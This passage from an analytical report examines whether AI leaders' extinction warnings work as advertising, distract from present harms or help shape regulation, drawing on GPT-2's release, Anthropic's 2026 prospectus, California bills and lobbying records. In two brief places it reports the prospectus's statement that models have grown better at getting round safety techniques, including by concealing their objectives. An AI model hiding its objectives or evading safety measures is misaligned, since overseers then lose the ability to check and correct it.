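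The charge that extinction warnings are hype combines claims about advertising, distraction and reputation. Different critics make these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The critics

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and presents them as threats. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors a "mind-control ray", by which he means an exaggerated claim about how well Meta can make people buy things. Critics who are horrified by Meta's mind control have believed that claim. Vinsel's main targets were academics and journalists, though he later discussed predictions of AI doom on a Vice podcast.

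Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made a similar complaint in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited a paper they wrote with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* they said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, calls AI's harms "real and present" and blames the people and corporations that use the systems. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*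 notes that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. Musk signed the letter, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, so this criticism was not originally about most of the executives who now face it.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, has accused AI companies of using extinction warnings to their advantage. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that tobacco firms answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, and that even the nuclear industry played down catastrophes. AI executives instead talk up a future danger. He thinks this makes present harms look small and lets executives argue that only the companies building the technology can control it.

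Michael Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, makes the most moderate version of the charge that extinction warnings sell the product. Jacob Coxon had insisted that the fear inside the companies was no marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". This version is hard to refute because it fits any motive, but it still implies that fear makes somebody more willing to pay.

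### Customers and the release of GPT-2

If danger sold AI to the public, we would expect companies to advertise it. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies showed people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. He thinks the warnings promote AI separately, by leading people to assume that a system capable of destroying civilisation can also answer email. That is possible, but he gives no evidence that anybody bought a subscription for this reason. Customers also want a product that does what they ask, and a warning that AI may escape human control suggests that it might not.

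Withholding a model advertises its power better than warning of extinction does. OpenAI provided an early example in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It did not mention extinction, but many headlines said the company had built an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results.

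OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The publicity came at a useful time for OpenAI, which set up a profit-making arm the month after the announcement. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But investors had other reasons for interest, since GPT-2 was a real technical advance. OpenAI also gave the full model away within nine months. The hype charge fits GPT-3 better. In 2020 OpenAI kept that model on its own computers and sold access to it, citing the need to respond to misuse and the need for income. Both reasons supported the same decision, and outsiders had no way to tell how much each had counted.

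GPT-2 did not cause the harm OpenAI feared, but the danger was real and OpenAI was only a few years early. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic now tells investors that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and that it lists phishing among the likely misuses of its models. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm had a reason to be sceptical when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but GPT-2 is poor evidence about what a much stronger model can do.

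### What the share offerings reward

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to regulators on 1 June, and OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, did the same that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Critics could therefore point to an obvious financial motive when the leaders of both companies spoke about catastrophe in September.

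An investor might reasonably like a warning of extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp observe that profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share will be worth $100 if the technology is as powerful as promised and $20 if it disappoints. An investor who thinks these outcomes equally likely would pay $60. If a warning persuades the investor that the chance of powerful AI is 60%, the value rises to $68, and allowing for a 5% chance that everyone dies lowers it only to about $65. But if the warning also leads to rules that cut the $100 to $80, the share is worth at most $56. The effect of a warning on the share price therefore depends largely on how governments respond.

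The stock market provided a rough test on Monday 14 September, after Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk agreed. Nvidia closed down 3.3% and Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported a 1% fall in the Nasdaq index. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, but SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

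These falls are evidence that investors dislike a slowdown, which is different from disliking a warning. Shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that companies that buy huge numbers of chips could profit from buying fewer, and the same might be true of Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman had also just ruled out an OpenAI listing that year, which was another reason for SoftBank's shares to fall.

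Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October, is a better source because it shows what the company told prospective investors. Anthropic warned them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave might decline. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

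The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It fills 93 of 335 pages, whereas SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Most of Anthropic's 93 pages are about things other than extinction, including competition, regulation and the loss of key staff. Existential risk gets only a brief mention (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

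That counts against the idea that extinction attracts investors, because a company that believed this would have emphasized it more. The warnings that do appear are weak evidence either way, since investors can sue over a prospectus that omits a serious known risk, and a company whose chief executive has publicly warned of catastrophe could hardly leave it out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about risks to everybody else. That is partly because a prospectus presents every risk, including extinction, as a risk to shareholders.

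However, the founders' letter to investors supports Serazio's argument. They wrote that AI harnesses "cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which puts the danger and the selling point in the same sentence.

Extinction warnings did not put investors off Anthropic. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), which was above the expected range and valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares jumped on their first day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). But Anthropic had taken in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous three months, and that seems enough to explain the demand. Its commitment to safety may even have lowered the price a little. Axios' *Anthropic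 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic's legal form obliges it to balance their interests against humanity's.

OpenAI has had less success. Altman said in September that safety work made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported a financial reason in June, that he was holding out for a higher valuation. OpenAI was also trying to raise money privately. By December it had cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. Alarm about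 extinction was high that autumn, so OpenAI's difficulty raising money suggests that such alarm does not reliably attract investment.

### Attention to present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors made the best-known statement of the claim that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. They urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). If they are right, hearing about extinction should make people less concerned about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs.

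Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the three sets differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

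The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study. The 0.12-point rise in the third could have been chance, given how many hypotheses the researchers tested.

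One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. In the larger third study, the difference was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction. Whatever they had read, participants in that study thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

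This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget about bias or unemployment. It is less relevant to newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. The researchers decided what everybody read, so they could not observe an editor dropping a story about discrimination to make room for one about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

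As evidence, Kayser-Bril notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. This shows that extinction gained attention, but it doesn't show that other harms received less. The European Union kept the AI Act's rules on systems used in hiring, policing and credit when it passed the law in 2024. Kayser-Bril notes that von der Leyen later sought to weaken much of the Act, but he does not show that fear of extinction was the reason.

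*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that extinction warnings had distracted American politicians from AI's other harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. These few measures cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. But the people who allege distraction have not produced a clear case of it.

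Company leaders have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved everyone's full attention, and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. An executive who wants no new rules for powerful models can dismiss extinction warnings as a distraction, just as easily as another executive can use them to distract from current problems.

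Extinction warnings might also suit the companies because they frighten people without moving them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health increase concern more. An executive who wanted to talk about danger without provoking a protest movement would therefore do well to choose extinction, though saying nothing would be a better way to avoid protest altogether.

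### A reputation for responsibility

Müller and Spielkamp argue that safety research lets companies look ethical while they avoid answering for harms they are causing now. If so, companies can be expected to use their warnings to set themselves apart from less careful rivals, as Anthropic does. Its founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", and Ortutay reports that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The argument that a careful company should lead the field also depends on a reputation for being careful.

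A good reputation probably helps most with hiring. Researchers who fear AI are more likely to join a company whose leaders say they fear it too, and frontier companies compete hard for a small number of people. The reputation may also reassure business customers who don't want to buy from a reckless supplier.

Kayser-Bril goes too far, though, when he suggests that the executives present themselves as the only people able to control AI, since Altman asked for a government agency in 2015 and Hassabis asked for an international panel in 2023. Critics can also hold a company to its reputation for caution, as they did when Anthropic loosened its promise to pause. That risk is serious enough that Nolan counts Amodei's reputation among the five threats that stood out in the prospectus.

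### Companies that sell AI without the warning

If talk of extinction were good for business, more of the industry would use it. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Huang have all played down the danger, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that it was "overhyped". Huang was comparing AI to a microwave oven during the two years after ChatGPT appeared, when Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

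That reply is weaker than it looks, because those firms already had large profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had more use for a dramatic story, since they had to persuade strangers to pay for something that did not yet exist. Altman also softened his warnings as OpenAI grew richer. Perhaps he no longer needed them, as a cynic would say, or perhaps customers, investors and politicians disliked hearing them, which would mean they were never good advertising. The cynical account fits Hassabis badly, since he signed the extinction statement while running a laboratory that Google pays for.

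The fear is also older than the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves beyond human intelligence, and Musk and Altman both gave their warnings before OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he said that it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody really knows how to make one. This history rules out the theory that executives invented the danger to sell software, though they could still exploit the fear.

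Warnings also carry commercial risks. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that failing to keep its safety measures in step with its models could bring "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Swoboda and colleagues think deliberately frightening the public would be a risky strategy, because frightened people ask for more regulation now. Some kinds of regulation might help the largest companies, but they cannot count on getting those kinds.

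*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) suggests that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone anyway. The first claim goes further than the evidence, which does not show deliberate deception or even that the warnings increase sales. Serazio's argument still holds. Leaders who describe AI as powerful enough to end the world are also making the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and Anthropic gains from looking like the company that takes the danger seriously.

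How well a warning works as advertising depends on its content. A company pitching to investors could more easily say that its technology may soon be more powerful than any government than that its models hide their objectives and it may get worse at noticing. Anthropic gave a warning close to the second one deep in the risk factors section of its prospectus.

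## Do the warnings help companies shape regulation?

Warnings of extinction might also help the leading AI companies by persuading governments to pass rules that those companies can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot. Critics call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The suspicion is fair, since DuPont and Philip Morris both asked for rules they expected to profit from. But an industry can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and AI companies' lobbying since 2022 mostly fits that pattern better.

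### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was limits on the weight of trucks. Every American state had these limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so Stigler expected the railways to fight them hardest in states where the average rail journey was short. He found that limits were stricter in those states. They were looser where farmers, another powerful group, owned many trucks, and where the roads were good. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, but one that served two or more, and so competed with the railways, could carry only 7,000.

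Stigler also argued that an industry would want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. An industry with enough political power will therefore try to control who may enter. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938. Producers also want governments to hold back substitutes for their products, as butter makers want them to do with margarine.

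Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the theory is now so closely tied to the phrase "regulatory capture" that people forget Stigler never used it in the article. An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler himself saw limits to what an industry could get. He argued that once politicians are involved, small firms have more influence than their market share would give them. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

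More recent research has found a different pattern, in which firms weaken rules or get rid of them. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book of studies on capture, call this "corrosive" capture. They think it is probably now more common than Stigler's kind, in which established firms use rules to keep others out. Another ProMarket article makes a similar point about banking, where the industry won looser rules and higher profits without necessarily trying to stifle competition.

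Moss and Carpenter also warn against concluding that whoever benefits from a rule must have captured it, since every rule benefits somebody. In 1927 American regulators refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and the makers of radio sets, had supported the decision. Later writers attributed it to the quiet influence of existing broadcasters, but there is essentially no historical evidence of that.

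A regulation captured by companies may still be worth having. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on AI testing prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion to run, and that company influence wastes another $3 billion. The public is still $3 billion better off than with no law, so it makes sense to repair the law. Repeal would make sense only if the waste exceeded $6 billion.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

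In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the American government. He expected companies to be grateful for his help in removing expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which made the laws respectable. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

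The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" comparison to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from start-ups as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful but settles less than he suggests, because alcohol did do harm, and the Baptists could be right about the danger even though the bootleggers profited. An AI executive may also be sincerely afraid and well placed to gain. Since a sincere executive can still ask for a bad rule, the rule itself needs to be examined.

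### How strict rules could favour the largest companies

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a testing law costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a firm earning $50 million and 0.1% for one earning $10 billion. If both had a 15% profit margin before the law, the small firm's $7.5 million profit becomes a $2.5 million loss, while the large firm's profit falls from $1.5 billion to $1.49 billion.

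But the large firm has still lost $10 million. If it took over all the small firm's customers at the same profit margin, it would gain only $7.5 million, so the law would have to drive out at least two such rivals before the large firm gained overall. Exempting every firm with revenue below $500 million would remove this advantage. The heaviest burden, 2% of revenue, would then fall on a firm just above that threshold.

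Well-meant rules in other industries have had similar effects. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples: established drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed after the United States tightened its banking rules in 2010.

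Licences can raise a newcomer's costs, and may also prevent it from selling anything until an agency approves. Rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could remove some of the cheapest competition. For example, a law that required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect ban open weights, because a developer can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Such a law might also be a good one if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

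### What the leaders asked for and what the companies lobbied for

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above a threshold of capabilities (AIwire, 2023). He agreed when Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences. He also raised the risk to small firms before anyone accused him of wanting to hurt them, saying that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects (transcript by Lima-Strong). Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside him, said regulatory capture was the other obvious danger, since heavy burdens could keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing. IBM's witness opposed creating an agency at all.

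OpenAI had been less keen on regulation in private. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022 over the draft AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In a paper it sent them, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. That distinction would have moved much of the regulatory burden from OpenAI to its customers. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. But OpenAI got only part of what it wanted, because the final law of 2024 placed separate duties on the developers of the most capable models.

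In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut down models under their control. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded almost every start-up. Altman had asked for considerably stricter regulation a year earlier, but OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor. The company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency and of penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

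A milder law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents, but its main duties, including publishing how they manage catastrophic risks, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not openly oppose the bill, but it asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. In March 2025, it had also asked the White House to relieve companies of the many AI laws that states were proposing.

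By then Altman had publicly dropped the idea of licences. Fortune (2025) contrasted his Senate appearance that May with the one two years earlier. He now advised Congress to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Someone who wanted licences to keep out small competitors would have had more reason to push for them in 2025, when OpenAI was much larger and cheap Chinese models had begun to compete with it.

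Anthropic moved in the other direction in June 2026, when Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a release or reverse it. Amodei said Anthropic would put substantial money behind the proposal.

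He said he had not asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 which tests would matter, and a rigid law might have made companies spend most of their effort on the wrong ones. He said this had happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, and gave it as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047. The explanation is plausible, but a company that preferred to write its own rules for as long as possible would say the same thing, and the essay alone is not enough to tell which reason counted for more.

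### How influence works

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about corporate influence on American AI policy. Kevin Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, and RAND's supporters paid for the study. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

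Wei and colleagues count company influence as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured yet by that definition. The majority worried that companies would end up with weak rules or none. The idea that companies might use AI policy to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those interviewees doubted it. One thought AI companies had no profits to protect yet, which was a better argument in early 2024 than it is now. The other said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, because hardly anyone can afford to enter the market.

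Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and offered their own voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the starting point for law. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13 interviews, funding academic research in ten and withholding information in nine. Seven interviewees mentioned executives' social and technical prestige, which makes officials more inclined to agree with them, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

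Some of this influence is hard to avoid. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and most of those people in this field work for the dominant companies. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency unless Congress gave it scientific expertise as well as money.

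The interviews are better evidence of how companies seek influence than of how often they succeed. The researchers did not choose the interviewees at random, and they asked only about harmful influence. They also held the interviews before SB 1047 was introduced or soon after, so the study does not cover the fights that followed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) later reached a similar conclusion from a search of 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The search found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape were among the most common. The count includes tactics that appeared in the articles, whether or not they succeeded.

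### David Sacks's accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay arguing that some fear of AI was appropriate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

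Amodei answered in a public statement a week later. He noted that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing from hurting them. He also said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, but had supported state laws because Congress had not passed one.

Amodei has the stronger argument about start-ups. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would not have backed a law that exempts most of them. Sacks could reply that dozens of state laws together are a burden even if each one is mild, and that a legislature can lower a threshold later. But neither point shows that Anthropic wanted those outcomes.

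A more convincing charge is that regulation gives Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. A former congressional staff member whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a big company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays little extra while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had been publishing a safety policy for two years before SB 53 made one compulsory, so the law probably cost it less than it cost a large company that had published less. But a company that sincerely believed its precautions were necessary would also want everybody to adopt them, and it is hard to see how the public loses if they do.

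People who accuse others of capture may have interests of their own. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on LessWrong, is named after the tactic of crying "regulatory capture" to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate accusations are sincere, citing Andreessen's firm as one example. Before joining the White House, Sacks had a career investing in technology companies, many of which would benefit from lighter rules. He could still be right despite that background, as Amodei could despite his shares.

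### Rival political groups

The disagreement drew heavy spending in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over a patchwork of state ones, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups.

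In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Amodei thanks Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped to found the group, for comments on his June essay. Anthropic is spending money to get the rules it wants, as capture theory predicts. But on these early figures the money against strict rules was several times larger, and some of it came from the president of a company whose chief executive had once asked for licences.

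### The antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

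American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit competition unreasonably. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made such an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are usually not enough. If the subscribers can show one, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped members of an engineers' society from competing on price, and rejected the society's argument that cheap engineering would be dangerous.

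Companies have much more legal freedom to lobby together. In 1961, in a case about railways that campaigned for stricter laws against trucks, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not forbid competitors to ask jointly for legislation, even if they mean to harm a rival. AI companies can therefore, with little legal risk, ask Congress to slow everybody down, but they might break the law by agreeing among themselves to slow down. This somewhat supports Amodei's request, because a company serious about a voluntary slowdown would need to talk to its competitors.

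A narrow waiver could let companies share test results and warnings about hackers without discussing prices or release dates. A broader one that let them agree on the speed of development would be much closer to allowing a cartel, since the leading companies would keep their lead and customers would wait longer for better products.

### Strict rules or weak ones?

If AI leaders were using fear to keep out competitors, we would expect them to push for rules that heavily burden small rivals, and to get some of those rules adopted. The table compares the main proposals with that expectation.

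| Rule | Effect on smaller rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, proposed by Altman in 2023 | Possibly heavy, depending on the threshold | No such law by mid-2026, and Altman had changed his mind |
| High-risk status for general-purpose AI in the EU, opposed by OpenAI in 2022 | Possibly heavy | Not adopted, though the largest models have separate duties |
| SB 1047, opposed by OpenAI | Slight, since it covered only very expensive models | Vetoed in 2024 |
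| SB 53, backed by Anthropic | Slight, since the main duties start at $500 million in revenue | Law since 2025 |
| Limits on chip sales to China, backed by Anthropic | Heavy for Chinese companies | In force since 2022, with later changes |
| Compulsory testing, proposed by Amodei in 2026 | Depends on the computing threshold | A proposal |

The limits on chip exports to China are the best example of a strict rule that helps the leading American companies. They make it harder for Chinese developers to train the low-priced models that compete with American ones, and Amodei wants to extend them. But the United States introduced them for military reasons in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and fear of extinction had little to do with the decision.

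Otherwise the record fits corrosive capture better. The strictest proposals failed, and OpenAI helped to defeat one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats". It describes a larger risk that other threatened groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would use an AI regulator to protect their own jobs.

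Corrosive capture is not proven either, because weak rules may have other causes. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Many legislators sincerely fear falling behind China. Wei and colleagues' definition also requires that the result be bad for the public, and people who think AI is fairly safe would say the veto benefited the public.

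The arguments that worked best for the companies, about innovation and China, were also mostly the opposite of an extinction warning. Telling legislators that a product might kill them does little to prevent regulation. If the warnings help companies keep rules weak, they probably do so indirectly, by letting companies decide what counts as safe. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes this argument about military AI. It contrasts military AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a risk limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and let society decide how much to accept. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety organisations now measure the risk and also decide how much is acceptable. They cite an arms race and speculative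 "existential" dangers to justify adopting AI quickly, and have loosened the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case".

Khlaaf and West are right that no legislature has set an acceptable level of risk for frontier AI. They are less convincing when they treat companies and safety campaigners as a single group, since many campaigners want the companies to stop. Amodei's proposal would move part of the decision to the government, which could block a model whatever its developer thought of the risk. It could also allow both kinds of capture. A low computing threshold would cover small developers. If companies chose and paid the private evaluators, those evaluators would have a reason to be lenient. Wei and colleagues' interviewees already doubted that AI auditors were independent enough.

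## What access to governments adds

Unlike most people who publish warnings about AI, the heads of frontier AI companies can also deliver theirs in person to presidents and finance ministers. They use this access for more than lobbying over particular laws. A photograph of an executive with a prime minister is evidence that they met, but showing influence requires evidence that officials later said or did something they would not have otherwise.

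### What an executive can do with access

The simplest benefit of access is that officials hear the warning. Truman did not see the Chicago scientists' petition before Hiroshima, and an AI executive with a serious warning is unlikely to have that problem. The drawback is that officials may hear too little from anyone else. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave most of the responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to developers and to governments and other rule-makers, but they judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Those vulnerable groups are not represented when a chief executive meets a minister in private.

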